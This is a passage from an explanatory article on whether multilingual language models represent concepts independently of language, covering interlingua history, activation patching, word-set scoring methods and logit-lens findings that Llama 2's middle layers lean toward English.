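# Translation as a test of whether language models represent concepts apart from languages

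## What would it mean for a language model to hold a concept apart from any language?

A large language model is a neural network trained to predict how a text continues. Most such models learn from text in many languages, and many can translate a French word into Chinese without separate training in translation. The network converts the text into vectors, which are long lists of numbers, and alters them step by step to produce a prediction. Researchers who study these vectors want to know whether some of them represent a meaning independently of any particular language.

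Suppose a model reads "cat" in an English sentence and "Katze" in a German one. It may reach much the same internal state both times, one that represents the animal. Or it may reach two different states, one for each language, and have learned in training that they correspond. Translations alone don't distinguish these cases, because either kind of model can translate "Katze" as "cat".

Researchers conventionally use capitals, as in CAT, for a concept considered apart from its words. They call such a concept "abstract" only in the sense that it does not depend on any particular word, so the term covers physical objects as well as ideas like justice. *Separating Tongue from Thought* (Dumas, Wendler and colleagues, 2024) took its concepts from a list of 200 "picturable" words of Basic English, so a typical test case is BOOK, LEMON or CLOUD.

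The answer has some practical importance. Developers often use only English examples to train a model to follow instructions or avoid harmful output, and the training carries over to other languages. A representation shared by all the languages would explain why, but it could also let cultural biases spread from one language to the others.

### Three possible arrangements

The model might keep separate representations for each language. "Katze" would produce a German representation and "cat" an English one, and the model would translate between them using a mapping learned for that pair of languages. In the strict version, ten languages would require 90 separate mappings, one for each ordered pair.

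English might instead serve as an internal intermediary. To translate "Katze" into Chinese, the model would first find the English word "cat" and then translate that into Chinese. The training data makes this somewhat plausible, because English accounts for 89.70 per cent of the training text of Llama 2, a family of models from Meta, against 0.17 per cent for German and 0.13 per cent for Chinese. *Do Llamas Work in English?* (Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2024), the source of these figures, cites an Estonian news report that described a chatbot as thinking in English and translating at the last moment. If that were literally true, a translation from German to Chinese could lose a distinction that English does not make.

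The model might instead map words from every language to one shared representation, and from it produce a word in whichever language the context requires. For ten languages, it would then need ten mappings into the representation and ten out of it.

Real models need not fit any of these exactly. A model could represent most of a concept the same way in every language and the rest differently in each. A shared representation can also be hard to distinguish from an English intermediary, because it could lie closer to English words than to Chinese ones. Wendler and colleagues came to favour this kind of explanation for Llama 2, in which the model uses concepts that are biased toward English.

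### The idea before 2024

People hoped for a language-independent code, usually called an interlingua, long before computers existed. In a 1629 letter, Descartes described a dictionary that would give one number to *aimer*, *amare*, *philein* and all their synonyms, so that anyone who owned it could read a book written in those numbers. In 1668, John Wilkins attempted to classify all "things and notions", and Hutchins treats his scheme as a genuine interlingua in *The precursors and the pioneers*, a history of early machine translation.

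The idea reached computing through the mathematician Warren Weaver. In his memorandum *Translation*, Weaver (1949) compared speakers of different languages to people shouting from closed towers that share one open basement. He suggested that the way to translate might be to go down to the basement and come up again in another tower. He also described something close to the English intermediary when he wrote that a Russian article was "really written in English", only in strange symbols. The mathematician Norbert Wiener had already told him in 1947 that the boundaries of words in different languages were too vague for mechanical translation to be very hopeful. Engineers nonetheless designed interlingual systems, which analyse each sentence into a language-independent form and generate the translation from it.

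In those systems people designed the common code. Later evidence suggested that something like it could arise from text alone. Mikolov, Le and Sutskever (2013), in *Exploiting Similarities among Languages for Machine Translation*, trained a vector for every word from the company the word keeps, separately for English and for Spanish. They then took 5,000 frequent English words with their Spanish translations and looked for a single matrix $W$ that minimises

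$$\sum_i \lVert W x_i - z_i \rVert^2,$$

where $x_i$ is the vector of an English word and $z_i$ that of its translation. On the next 1,000 words by frequency, the Spanish vector nearest to $Wx$ belonged to the right word in 53 per cent of cases, and the right word was among the nearest five in 75 per cent. (The figure of "almost 90%" in the paper's abstract applies to roughly half of the words, those on which the method was most confident.) So the two vocabularies have similar shapes, though only approximately: *Characterizing Departures from Linearity in Word Translation* (2018) found that the best matrix changes from one neighbourhood of words to another, and changes more the further apart the neighbourhoods lie.

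Mikolov and colleagues trained the English and Spanish vectors separately, so the two languages had no common state. A simple map between the two sets of vectors is therefore consistent with separate but well-linked representations.

*Google's Multilingual Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) describes a single network trained to translate between English and Portuguese and between English and Spanish. It could then translate directly from Portuguese into Spanish, a pair absent from its training. It scored 24.75 on BLEU (a measure of overlap with human translations), against 31.50 for a system trained on that pair. In a related network for English, Japanese and Korean, the internal vectors for sentences with the same meaning clustered together regardless of language. The researchers took this as evidence for an interlingua, a representation shared across languages. In one model, however,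 the vectors for many of the Portuguese-to-Spanish translations lay in a separate region, and those translations tended to be worse.

Translation systems of this type learn from paired sentences, which might push their representations of different languages together. Multilingual BERT, a Google model, instead learned to fill in missing words in the Wikipedias of 104 languages, with nothing to mark which sentences corresponded. Pires, Schlinger and Garrette (2019), in *How multilingual is Multilingual BERT?*, trained it further to label parts of speech in Urdu, and it labelled Hindi with 91 per cent accuracy, although the two languages use different scripts. When it was trained on English and tested on Japanese, its accuracy was only 49.4 per cent. They also computed the average difference between the vectors of English sentences and those of their German translations. When they added this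 difference to an English sentence's vector, the nearest German sentence was the correct translation more than half the time in all but the bottom layers. The model therefore represented the two languages in different places, but the offset between them was fairly regular.

In *Emerging Cross-lingual Structure in Pretrained Language Models*, Wu, Conneau and colleagues (2019) investigated why models represent different languages similarly. They trained small two-language models and removed what the languages had in common. Removing every shared vocabulary item lowered accuracy by only about one point on a test of whether one sentence follows from another. Giving each language its own input vectors and its own copy of the bottom six of eight layers lowered it by nearly 30 points, leaving the model at about chance in Russian and Chinese. Shared parameters therefore mattered far more than shared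 vocabulary. But the researchers could also use a linear map to align BERT models they had trained on one language each, which shared no parameters, so similar geometry can arise with or without a common representation.

### From tokens to a prediction

The newer experiments use transformers that continue a text from left to right. They process the text as tokens, each a whole word or a piece of one. For instance, the French word "nuage" (cloud) can begin with the token "nu". Llama 2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. For each token in the text, the model first looks up a fixed vector, which is 4,096 numbers long in the smallest version.

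These vectors then pass through a series of layers, 32 in the smallest Llama 2. At every position in the text, a layer computes a new vector and adds it to the one already there:

$$h_i^{(j)} = h_i^{(j-1)} + u_i^{(j)}, \qquad u_i^{(j)} = f_j\big(\{h_k^{(j-1)} : k \le i\}\big)$$

Here $h_i^{(j)}$ is the vector at position $i$ after layer $j$, $u_i^{(j)}$ is what layer $j$ adds there, and $f_j$ is the computation that produces this addition; $k$ runs over the positions up to and including $i$. Researchers call the running total at each position the residual stream. Two features of the formula matter for experiments. First, $f_j$ uses only the vectors at position $i and earlier positions, so information flows only forward through the text. Second, the vector has the same number of entries at every layer, so researchers can compare vectors from different layers or move a vector from one place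 to another.

After the final layer, the model multiplies the vector at the last position by a matrix that yields one score for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that add up to one. If token $t$ has score $z_t$, its probability is $e^{z_t}$ divided by the sum of $e^{z_s}$ over all tokens $s$. These probabilities form the next-token distribution, which is the model's whole output at that step. Everything the model has computed about the text can affect this distribution only through the vector at the last position.

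### Observing an activation and intervening on it

An activation is any of these internal vectors as it occurs in a particular run. One way to study activations is to observe them, for example by measuring how close the vector for "cat" is to the vector for "Katze", training a small classifier to identify the language from a vector, or reading a middle layer's vector as if it were the last layer's (the logit lens). The studies of BERT relied largely on such observations and on tests of how well a skill carries over between languages.

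A vector may contain information that later layers never use, so observation cannot establish whether the model uses what a researcher finds there. To find out, one has to change the vector and see whether the output changes. Dumas and colleagues give this as their reason for using activation patching.

Suppose a model outputs "nuage" when prompted for the French word for "cloud", and "citron" when prompted for the French word for "lemon". A researcher runs the first prompt and saves the vector at the last token of "cloud" after some layer. She then runs the second prompt up to the same layer, replaces the vector at the last token of "lemon" with the saved one, and runs the remaining layers. If the model now outputs "nuage", the saved vector carried what distinguishes a cloud from a lemon, and the later layers used it. If the model still outputs "citron", the saved vector may not have carried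 the meaning at that layer, or later positions may already have picked up the meaning of "lemon" from an earlier layer. Researchers therefore often replace the vectors at several consecutive layers.

The source run supplies the vector, and the target run receives it. A patch sets $h_i^{(j)}(T) = h_{i'}^{(j)}(S)$, where position $i'$ in the source prompt $S$ matches position $i$ in the target prompt $T$.

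Patches are informative at intermediate layers. If the researcher patches the last position after the final layer, the target run must give the source's answer, because the prediction depends on that vector alone. If she patches the same position before the first layer, and both prompts end in the same token, the patch changes nothing, because the two vectors are identical.

### The translation prompt

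For patching to be clean, the two prompts should differ in the thing under study and in little else. Wendler and colleagues devised a format that allows this, with four solved word pairs and a fifth word to translate. Dumas and colleagues kept the format and used five solved pairs. A complete prompt of that length, for translating CLOUD from English into French, looks like this:

```
English: "computer" - Français: "ordinateur"
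English: "book" - Français: "livre"
English: "snow" - Français: "neige"
English: "door" - Français: "porte"
English: "ant" - Français: "fourmi"
English: "cloud" - Français: "
```

The text ends with an opening quotation mark, so the most natural continuation is the French word. The labels and the five solved pairs convey the task without an instruction to translate.

A researcher can now change the meaning, the input language or the output language and leave the other two alone:

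| Concept | Input language | Output language | Last line of the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLOUD | English | French | English: "cloud" - Français: " |
| LEMON | English | French | English: "lemon" - Français: " |
| CLOUD | German | French | Deutsch: "Wolke" - Français: " |
| CLOUD | English | Italian | English: "cloud" - Italiano: " |

Changing the language also changes the five solved pairs, but the layout stays the same. Every version contains the last token of the word to be translated and a final stretch of text that ends in the same quotation mark. Researchers copy vectors between these places, which they can find in any version even when "Zitrone" takes more tokens than "lemon".

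The patch in the cloud-and-lemon example used English words on both sides, so it could not separate the concept from the English word. With this format, the source prompt can translate CLOUD from German into Italian while the target prompt translates LEMON from French into Chinese. If the patched model then produces the Chinese word for cloud, the patch has carried over the meaning without the source's output language, Italian. But the copied vector might still be specific to German, with the model converting it into Chinese. Distinguishing this from a shared representation takes a further experiment.

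The format is artificial, since people seldom use words in lists of quoted pairs, and Wendler and colleagues themselves call their tasks "toy-like". But the answer is short enough to score automatically. The researcher reads off the probability of "nu", the first token of "nuage". If a language has several words for the same thing, the researcher adds up the probabilities of their first tokens.

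## How is a concept turned into sets of words that can be measured?

A researcher has to decide which answers count as correct before she scores a translation prompt. Good translations count as failures if her list is too short, and unrelated words count as successes if it is too long. The list also limits which concepts she can use, because two answers that begin with the same token can't be told apart when only one token is measured.

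### Concepts, words and starting tokens

Dumas and colleagues write $C$ for a concept such as CAT, and $C^{\ell}$ for the version of it that belongs to language $\ell$. The word set $w(C^{\ell})$ contains the words that express $C$ in that language. For CAT in English (EN) and German (DE) they give

$$w(\text{CAT}^{\text{EN}}) = \{\text{“cat”}\}, \qquad w(\text{CAT}^{\text{DE}}) = \{\text{“Katze”}, \text{“Kater”}\}.$$

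In German, "Katze" is the everyday word for a cat of either sex and "Kater" means a tomcat, so the words in a set need not be exact synonyms. A word can also express more than one concept, as "Kater" does, since it can mean a hangover. The notation specifies only which words a person would accept as expressing $C$, and leaves open whether a model has any internal state that corresponds to it.

The next-token distribution has no entry for a word that consists of several tokens, so Dumas and colleagues replace every word in these sets with its starting token. In their example, the German set becomes {"Katze", "Kat"}, because "Katze" is a single token and "Kater" begins with the token "Kat". They keep the symbol $w$ for the new set, so $w(C^{\ell})$ means a set of starting tokens in every measurement.

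The probability that the model expresses concept $C$ in language $\ell$ is then

$$P(C^{\ell}) = \sum_{t \,\in\, w(C^{\ell})} P(t),$$

where $P(t)$ is the probability of token $t$ in the next-token distribution. The probabilities can simply be added because the alternatives exclude one another: exactly one token comes next. If several words begin with the same token, the sum includes that token once.

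The value depends on the prompt and, in a patching experiment, also on the source prompt and the layer. Dumas and colleagues leave these out of the notation to keep it short. The values for different languages do not have to add up to one, since a model that gives most of its probability to a wrong word will have low values for every language.

### A worked example

Here is an invented next-token distribution for a prompt that asks for the German word for "cat":

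| Next token | Invented probability |
|---|---|
| "Katze" | 0.62 |
| "Kat" | 0.12 |
| "Mie" | 0.04 |
| "Hund" (dog) | 0.03 |
| all other tokens together | 0.19 |

The starting tokens for CAT in German are "Katze" and "Kat", so $P(\text{CAT}^{\text{DE}}) = 0.62 + 0.12 = 0.74$.

A researcher who accepted only "Katze" would record 0.62 and treat the rest as error, even though "Kater" is also an acceptable answer. If her dictionary listed only "Kater", she would record 0.12 and might conclude that the model cannot translate the word.

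Using a single reference word can also make a patch look effective when it is not. Dumas and colleagues list "commerce", "magasin" and "boutique" as French words for SHOP. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a patch lowers the probability of "boutique" from 0.45 to 0.20, raises that of "magasin" from 0.30 to 0.55, and leaves "commerce" at 0.10. If "magasin" were the only reference, the score would rise from 0.30 to 0.55, even though the patch only moved probability from one correct word to another and left the total at 0.85.

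Starting tokens also lead to the opposite mistake. The token "Kat" begins "Kater", but it also begins "Katalog" (catalogue) and "Katastrophe" (catastrophe). If "er" completes the word, its probability is

$$P(\text{“Kater”}) = P(\text{“Kat”}) \times P(\text{“er”} \mid \text{“Kat”}),$$

where the last factor is the probability that the model continues with "er" once it has written "Kat". If that factor is 0.75, "Kater" has a probability of 0.09, and the other 0.03 belongs to words like "Katalog". The sum of 0.74 therefore includes 0.03 that it should not. It also leaves out the 0.04 on "Mie", which could begin "Mieze", a pet name for a cat. In this example the two errors nearly cancel, but a researcher cannot count on that.

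Wendler and colleagues used a wider definition than the one above, counting every token that matches the beginning of a word, with or without a space in front. For "flower" the set includes "f", "fl" and "flow", because a model can build the word from small or large pieces. This count should miss few correct spellings, but the shorter a token is, the more unrelated words it matches. For example, "f" also begins "fish" and "four". For Chinese and Russian, they also counted tokens that stand for single bytes, the units in which computers store characters. The byte they give for 花 (flower) begins the encoding of about 4,000 other characters.

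### Choosing pairs of concepts

In a patching experiment, the researcher must distinguish the words for the source and target concepts in several languages at once. Suppose the source prompt translates BOOK from German into Italian, and the target prompt translates LEMON from French into Chinese. After the patch, the model might produce the Italian or the Chinese word for either concept. *How Do Llamas Process Multilingual Text?* (Dumas, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2024), an earlier workshop version of the same study, tracked these four word sets and a fifth that contained the English words for both concepts. No token may belong to more than one of the five sets, so checking for overlap takes ten comparisons for each pair of concepts.

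The later version sets out how Dumas and colleagues chose the pairs:

1. Look up the words for each concept in BabelNet, a multilingual dictionary, in the languages of the experiment.
2. List every combination of a source concept and a target concept, and shuffle the list.
3. Go down the list, and skip a combination if the two concepts are the same or if their word sets share a token.
4. Keep the remaining combinations until there are 200.

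If the source and target concepts were the same, for example lemon, the model would produce the Chinese word for lemon whether or not it used the copied vector, and the researcher would learn nothing from the run.

If the words for two concepts began with the same token, that token's probability would count toward both answers. For instance, the French words "citron" (lemon) and "citrouille" (pumpkin) could both begin with the token "cit". If the source concept were LEMON and the target concept PUMPKIN, a high probability for "cit" would not show whether the patch had succeeded.

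The same confusion can arise between languages. Wendler and colleagues discarded the French word "photographier" because it begins with the same token, "photo", as the English "photograph", so that token cannot distinguish French from English. By the same reasoning, an experiment that tracks English and Italian separately could not use BANANA, because the word is "banana" in both.

Shuffling keeps the order of the list from affecting the result. An unshuffled list would typically begin by pairing one source concept with every target concept, so the first 200 pairs might include only one or two source concepts. A finding from those pairs could then apply only to a couple of words.

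The limit of 200 pairs is a compromise between precision and computation. With only a handful of pairs, a few odd words could skew the average. But patching each of the 32 layers of the smallest Llama 2 separately already takes 6,400 patched runs for 200 pairs.

These rules leave a small pool of concepts. In the first patching experiment, the 200 pairs contained only 41 different source concepts and 38 different target concepts. If all 200 words on the original list had been usable, a random draw of 200 pairs would have contained about 127 different source concepts, so most of the words were probably unusable. Shared starting tokens are a likely reason, and gaps in the dictionary may be another.

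Each source concept appears in about five pairs on average, so the 200 results are not fully independent. The published 95 per cent confidence intervals are calculated using the pairs as the sample, so they probably understate how much the averages would change with a new set of concepts.

### Where the words come from

Wendler and colleagues used machine translation, and Dumas and colleagues used BabelNet. *When Meanings Meet* (Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues, 2026) used human translations from Multi-SimLex, a collection of word pairs that native speakers of about a dozen languages have rated for similarity of meaning.

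| | Wendler and colleagues | Dumas and colleagues | Körner and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting list | Chinese words that are single tokens in Llama 2 | 200 picturable words of Basic English | nouns in Multi-SimLex |
| Words in other languages | DeepL, a machine translator | BabelNet | human translators |
| Accepted answers per language | one word | all listed synonyms | one word, with a later check by hand |
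| Score | probability of starting tokens | summed probability of starting tokens | share of whole words that are correct |
| Size | 139 Chinese, 104 German, 56 French and 115 Russian words | 200 pairs | 256 pairs from 398 concepts |

Wendler and colleagues started from Llama 2's tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. They searched its vocabulary for Chinese words, mostly nouns, that are single tokens and have single-token English translations. For such a word, the researcher can read the probability of the whole answer from the distribution, without relying on a fragment like "Kat". Chinese suits this method because many of its words are single tokens and it puts no spaces between them. A token can still be ambiguous, since 花 (flower) is also the first character of 花生 (peanut).

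They then used DeepL to translate the words into German, French and Russian. (Dumas and colleagues describe these as GPT-4 translations, but according to Wendler and colleagues, GPT-4 only wrote the English example sentences.) To help DeepL with ambiguous words, they had it translate each word together with an example sentence, and they removed sentences whose translation did not contain the expected word. They also removed any word that shared a starting token with its English equivalent. French ended up with about half as many words as Russian, presumably because many French words begin like their English equivalents, while Russian uses a different alphabet.

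One drawback is that the choice of concepts depends on a particular model's vocabulary. Another is that many of the words outside Chinese and English are not single tokens, so the researcher still has to work with fragments of them. Only 45 of the 104 German words, 31 of the 56 French words and 15 of the 115 Russian words are single tokens. In an additional test of Estonian, only one of 99 words was.

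Accepting only one translation is also a problem. On a fill-in-the-blank test in Estonian, the smallest Llama 2 had a success probability of 0 per cent. Wendler and colleagues remarked that the figure might rise if they included synonyms or had human experts create the examples. A low score in a language with little training data can therefore result from the test as well as from the model.

BabelNet addresses the lack of synonyms by grouping words into synsets, or synonym sets. Each synset represents one meaning and contains all the words for it across many languages. Grouping words by meaning also helps with ambiguity. Navigli, Bevilacqua and colleagues (2021) point out in *Ten Years of BabelNet* that words are both ambiguous and specific to a language, so a list of words alone does not identify meanings. The researcher still has to pick the right synset. In a related experiment with definitions,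 Dumas and colleagues used the first synset that BabelNet associates with each English word.

The set for SHOP includes "commerce", "magasin" and "boutique", so a model gets credit for any of them, and shifting from one to another doesn't change its score. BabelNet also covers far more languages than any hand-made list, because software compiles it from Wikipedia, Wiktionary, the English lexicon WordNet and other resources. It now covers 600 languages and has about 23 million entries. The sets change when BabelNet does, so an experiment may give slightly different values with a different version. The release note for version 5.3, for example, mentions 80 new languages and better matching between BabelNet's sources.

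Automatic compilation also lets in words that do not belong. *BabelNet meets Lexicography* (Navigli, 2014) is a first study of BabelNet's quality as a dictionary. BabelNet covered 50 languages at the time, but the study looked only at English and Italian, so at best it is reassuring for those two.

Körner and colleagues tried to expand their word list with BabelNet and found the results "overly generous", even after filtering for nouns and for BabelNet's quality labels. For "acid", it returned many street names for LSD. They suspect this was partly because their list includes abstract and rare terms such as "afterworld" and "acetylcholine". Dumas and colleagues probably met this problem less often because they used words like BOOK and LEMON. The problem is also worse in languages such as Welsh and Swahili, where dictionaries and software tend to be poorer and a researcher is less likely to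 notice a bad synonym.

Too many synonyms inflate $P(C^{\ell})$. Each added word also makes two sets more likely to overlap, and one overlap is enough to exclude the pair. Körner and colleagues, working with 11 languages, found that the expanded sets left very few usable pairs, so they dropped synonyms to keep a broad range of concepts.

Their alternative was Multi-SimLex, which Vulić, Ponti and colleagues (2020) originally created to test whether computer models' ratings of similarity in meaning match people's. They compiled 1,888 pairs of English words, including common and rare words, and concrete and abstract ones. By their standard, "graffiti" and "frescos" are similar because both are paintings on walls, whereas "painter" and "frescos" only tend to occur together. They had people translate the pairs into 11 other languages under the same instructions, and native speakers then rated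 how similar the two words in each pair were.

Körner and colleagues ignored the ratings and split the pairs up, which left a parallel word list of 2,147 concepts. They took only nouns from this list, formed new pairs, and kept those in which the two concepts shared no word in any language.

This rule compares whole words, so it is looser than the one in Dumas and colleagues' procedure. "Citron" and "citrouille" could appear together, even if both began with "cit". The looser rule helps explain how the set could contain 398 concepts when the picturable-word experiment had at most 79.

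Multi-SimLex's main advantage for low-resource languages is that people made its translations. It includes Welsh and Swahili, for which automatic synonym lists are least dependable. But a researcher who wants a language outside the dataset has to find translators and repeat the work. Also, because each concept has only one translation, a model can give a good answer that doesn't match the reference.

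All three methods depend on English. Wendler and colleagues required an English translation for each Chinese word, Dumas and colleagues began with Basic English, and Multi-SimLex used its English version as the source for the other languages. None of these tests could therefore include a concept that English has no word for. Even for the concepts they do include, Vulić and colleagues warn that the overlap in meaning between equivalent words is sometimes far from exact.

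### First token or whole word

Körner and colleagues explain why they did not rely on starting tokens with the example of the English words "organ" and "organizer", which may share a first token. If the correct answer is "organ" but the model is about to write "organizer", the measured probability can be close to one even though the answer is wrong. The collision rule does not prevent this error, because it compares only the words that the researcher tracks, and "organizer" may not be among them.

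Körner and colleagues therefore let the model write five tokens and kept the text before the first closing quotation mark. If $y_i$ is the expected word in test case $i$ and $\hat{y}_i$ is what the model wrote, the accuracy over $N$ cases is

$$\text{Acc} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\{\hat{y}_i = y_i\},$$

where $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ equals 1 if the two match and 0 if they do not. With "organ" as the reference, "organizer" now scores 0.

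In practice, the check was a little more lenient than the formula. An answer also passed if it began with the expected word and continued, as in "absence of desire" for "absence". The expected word has to end at a word boundary, or "organizer" would pass for "organ". The limit of five tokens could also cut off long words in languages that the tokenizer breaks into small pieces. This should matter little for the patching experiments, since the answers were in English, Russian or Chinese.

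Whole-word scoring loses information that $P(C^{\ell})$ keeps. If the model always writes the likeliest next token, "Katze" gets the same score whether its probability is 0.62 or 0.99. A patch that raises the correct word's probability from 0.05 to 0.40 may still score zero because another word is more likely. Starting-token probabilities show such changes and need only one step of prediction, so they suit an experiment that traces how the output changes from layer to layer. Whole-word scoring is the safer choice for showing that the model can produce a translation.

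Even with longer answers, a correct translation can be missing from the reference words. Multi-SimLex gives "femme" as the French for "wife", but "femme" also means "woman". When a model translated it as "woman", the automatic scoring counted an error. It also counted an error when the model left "balustrade" unchanged, because the dataset's answer was "rail". Körner and colleagues therefore had native speakers check outputs from the main patching experiment and mark synonyms as correct before the researchers drew conclusions about how shared representations develop during training.

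## Do the middle layers pass through English?

Wendler and colleagues looked for signs of English inside Llama 2 as it translated German, French and Russian words into Chinese. At each layer, they compared the model's internal vector with the Chinese answer and with the English word for the same thing. In the middle layers, the vector was closer to the English word. Later studies have mostly found the same in models trained mainly on English, but researchers disagree about what it means.

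### How the logit lens works

A model normally applies its output matrix only once, after the last layer. Since the vectors have the same size at every layer, a researcher can also apply the matrix earlier and see which tokens it favours. This is the logit lens, which the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020. (Logits are the scores before softmax.) To use it on a translation prompt:

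1. Run the model on the prompt and save the vector at the last position after layer $j$.
2. Skip the remaining layers. Rescale the vector as the model does after its last layer, and multiply it by the output matrix $U$, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary.
3. Apply softmax to the resulting scores to get a probability for every token.
4. Add up the probabilities of the tokens that can begin the Chinese answer, and separately those that can begin its English equivalent.
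5. Repeat for every layer.

In symbols, the distribution at layer $j$ is

$$P^{(j)} = \text{softmax}\big(U \,\text{norm}(h_n^{(j)})\big),$$

where $h_n^{(j)}$ is the vector at the last position $n$ and "norm" is the rescaling. At the last layer, this is the model's actual prediction. At an earlier layer, it is what the model would predict if the remaining layers did nothing.

Wendler and colleagues illustrate this with a prompt for translating the French "fleur" into Chinese. The last layer correctly ranks 花 first, but several earlier layers rank "flower" first.

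A variant called the tuned lens first adjusts the vector with a correction trained separately for each layer to predict the last layer's vector. It often gives more readable results in early layers. Wendler and colleagues avoided it because the correction could learn to turn an English state into the Chinese output, which would hide the English state they were testing for.

### English first, then the output language

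They tested the versions of Llama 2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters (7B, 13B and 70B), which have 32, 40 and 80 layers. Besides translation, they used two tasks. In the repetition task, the model copies a word after four examples of copying in the same language. In the cloze task, it fills in the missing word of a definition, such as "ball" for something people use to play soccer and basketball. For translation into Chinese, they pooled 353 prompts from the three input languages. They also ran all three tasks with German, French and Russian as the output language.

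In the translation and cloze tasks, neither the Chinese word nor its English equivalent had noticeable probability in the first half of the layers. Around the middle, the probability of the English word rose sharply and then declined. The probability of the Chinese word rose slowly, overtook that of the English word, and then climbed steeply in the last five layers. All three model sizes showed this pattern. The German or French input word had a probability of about zero throughout, so the middle layers were not simply retaining it.

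Although copying a word requires no translation, English also came first in the repetition task for German, French and Russian, but less markedly. In Chinese, the correct word rose at least as fast as the English one. Wendler and colleagues suggest that tokenization might explain this difference, since all the Chinese words were single tokens and many of the others were not. But their additional test in Estonian does not fit this explanation well, because the copied Estonian word also overtook the English one in the middle layers, although only one of the 99 Estonian words was a single token.

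The 7B model never produced the right answer on the Estonian cloze test, but in its middle layers the lens gave the correct English word slightly more than zero probability. So in at least some cases the model seems to have represented the right concept and then failed to express it in Estonian. Mistral-7B, a model from a different developer, behaved like Llama 2.

### Entropy and token energy

For translation into Chinese in the 70B model, Wendler and colleagues also measured how concentrated the lens's predictions were and how closely the vectors lined up with the output tokens.

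The first quantity is entropy, $H = -\sum_t P(t)\log_2 P(t)$. It is zero if one token has all the probability, and about 15 bits if all of Llama 2's 32,000 tokens are equally likely. An entropy of one to two bits is equivalent to a choice among two to four equally likely tokens.

The second quantity, token energy, is their own. A token's score depends on how closely the internal vector $h$ points in the direction of that token's row in $U$. If part of $h$ is at right angles to all the rows, it has no effect on the scores, although later layers can still use it. Token energy estimates how much of $h$ lies in directions that do affect the scores:

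$$E(h)^2 = \frac{\frac{1}{v}\sum_{t}\cos^2(h, u_t)}{\frac{1}{v^2}\sum_{s,t}\cos^2(u_s, u_t)}$$

Here $u_t$ is the row for token $t$ and $v$ is the number of tokens. The cosine of two vectors is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The numerator is the average squared cosine between $h$ and the token vectors, and the denominator is the average squared cosine among the token vectors. If $h$ were the vector of a typical output token, $E(h)$ would be about 100 per cent.

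The three quantities together suggest three phases:

| Layers | Entropy | Token energy | Leading language |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–40 | about 14 bits | about 20% | none |
| 41–70 | 1–2 bits | about 20% | English |
| 71–80 | low, with a slight rise as Chinese takes over | rises from 20% to 30% | Chinese |

Wendler and colleagues interpret the phases as follows. In the first, the model works out what it has read, for instance by joining the pieces of a word, and its vectors are largely unrelated to any output token. In the second, it represents the concept it is about to express. In the third, it finds a word for that concept in the output language and discards whatever it no longer needs for the prediction.

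### An English word or a concept close to English?

One interpretation of the middle phase is that the model translates "Blume" into "flower" and then "flower" into 花. Wendler and colleagues prefer another, in which the middle layers represent the concept FLOWER in a "concept space" not made up of words in any language. English output tokens lie closer to the concepts than Chinese ones do because the model saw so much English in training. On this view, the model works through concepts that lean toward English rather than through English words.

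A made-up example with only three dimensions, loosely based on a sketch in their paper, shows how a vector can look English without containing an English word. The first number represents language (negative for English, positive for Chinese), the second the concept, and the third any other information:

| | Language | Concept | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output vector for "flower" | −0.6 | 0.8 | 0 |
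| Output vector for 花 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Middle-layer vector | 0 | 10 | 30 |

A token's score is the sum of the products of the matching entries. "Flower" scores $0.8 \times 10 = 8$, and 花 scores $0.6 \times 10 = 6$. If these were the only two tokens, softmax would give "flower" a probability of 88 per cent. The middle-layer vector is neutral between the languages, and "flower" scores higher only because its token has the larger concept component. If a later layer raises the first number from 0 to 20, the scores become −4 and 22, and the model outputs 花.

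The main evidence for this reading is the low token energy. If the middle layers held little besides the output vector for "flower", the energy should be far above 20 per cent. Since it isn't, most of the middle-layer vector must have some role other than favouring particular output tokens. Wendler and colleagues suggest that it carries information about the context and the target language, among other things.

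Low energy doesn't rule out an English word, however, because the vector might contain "flower" along with a lot of unrelated information. Even in the last layers, where the vector already specifies a Chinese word, the energy is only about 30 per cent.

The logit lens can't distinguish between the two readings. It always returns tokens, and the only tokens for FLOWER are words in particular languages, so a vector for the pure concept would still appear as the nearest word. The lens also misses anything that doesn't affect the scores, such as the 30 in the example. And because it doesn't intervene on the model, it can't show whether later layers use the English word it finds.

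### Models trained mainly on other languages

Researchers can at least check whether English is special. Zhong, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond English-Centric LLMs*, compared three 13B models. Japanese made up only 0.10 per cent of Llama 2's training data. Swallow is Llama 2 trained further on text that was 90 per cent Japanese. LLM-jp was trained from the start on equal amounts of English and Japanese. Many of the Japanese words took several tokens, so the researchers scored each whole word by multiplying the lens probabilities of its successive tokens.

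When the models produced Japanese, Llama 2's middle layers favoured English words, Swallow's showed a mixture of English and Japanese, and LLM-jp's showed mostly Japanese. LLM-jp's reported training mix did not include Chinese or French, and its middle layers favoured Japanese words before it produced Chinese and English words before it produced French. So a model can have more than one intermediate language, and the output language affects which one appears. Swallow was an exception when translating between French and Chinese, since Japanese was more prominent when the target was French than when it was Chinese.

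Zhong and colleagues also asked questions whose answers depend on the country, such as the month in which the Japanese school year starts. They report that the middle layers favoured the answer that fits the culture of the intermediate language, and that later layers corrected it. They used only a small set of questions, but if the result holds more widely, the bias affects the content of the model's representations as well as which words lie nearest to them.

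Trinley, Nakai and colleagues (2025), in *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?*, applied the logit lens to Aya-23-8B, a model trained on a more balanced mixture of 23 languages. When it translated from English to Chinese, several languages appeared in layers 20 to 27, including Japanese, which was neither the input nor the output language. English was still the strongest. On the same task, Chinese words led in most layers of a version of Llama 2 adapted to Chinese. Because English was the input language and Chinese the output language, this task provides weaker evidence for an intermediate language than German-to-Chinese translation would. Japanese and Chinese also share many characters, although the word lists came from Dumas and colleagues, who had tried to keep the languages' tokens separate.

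These results show that the intermediate language depends on the training data. They fit both readings, because a model could translate through Japanese words just as it could through English ones.

### The semantic hub hypothesis

A model with no dominant language provides a better test. In *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024) proposed that language models process all kinds of input in one shared space. The name comes from a neuroscience theory that a central "hub" in the brain combines information from areas specialised in sight, hearing and so on.

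First, inputs with the same meaning should produce similar vectors in the middle layers. Suppose $x$ is an English sentence, $x'$ its Chinese translation and $y$ an unrelated Chinese sentence. If $M$ gives the middle-layer vector and "sim" measures similarity, then

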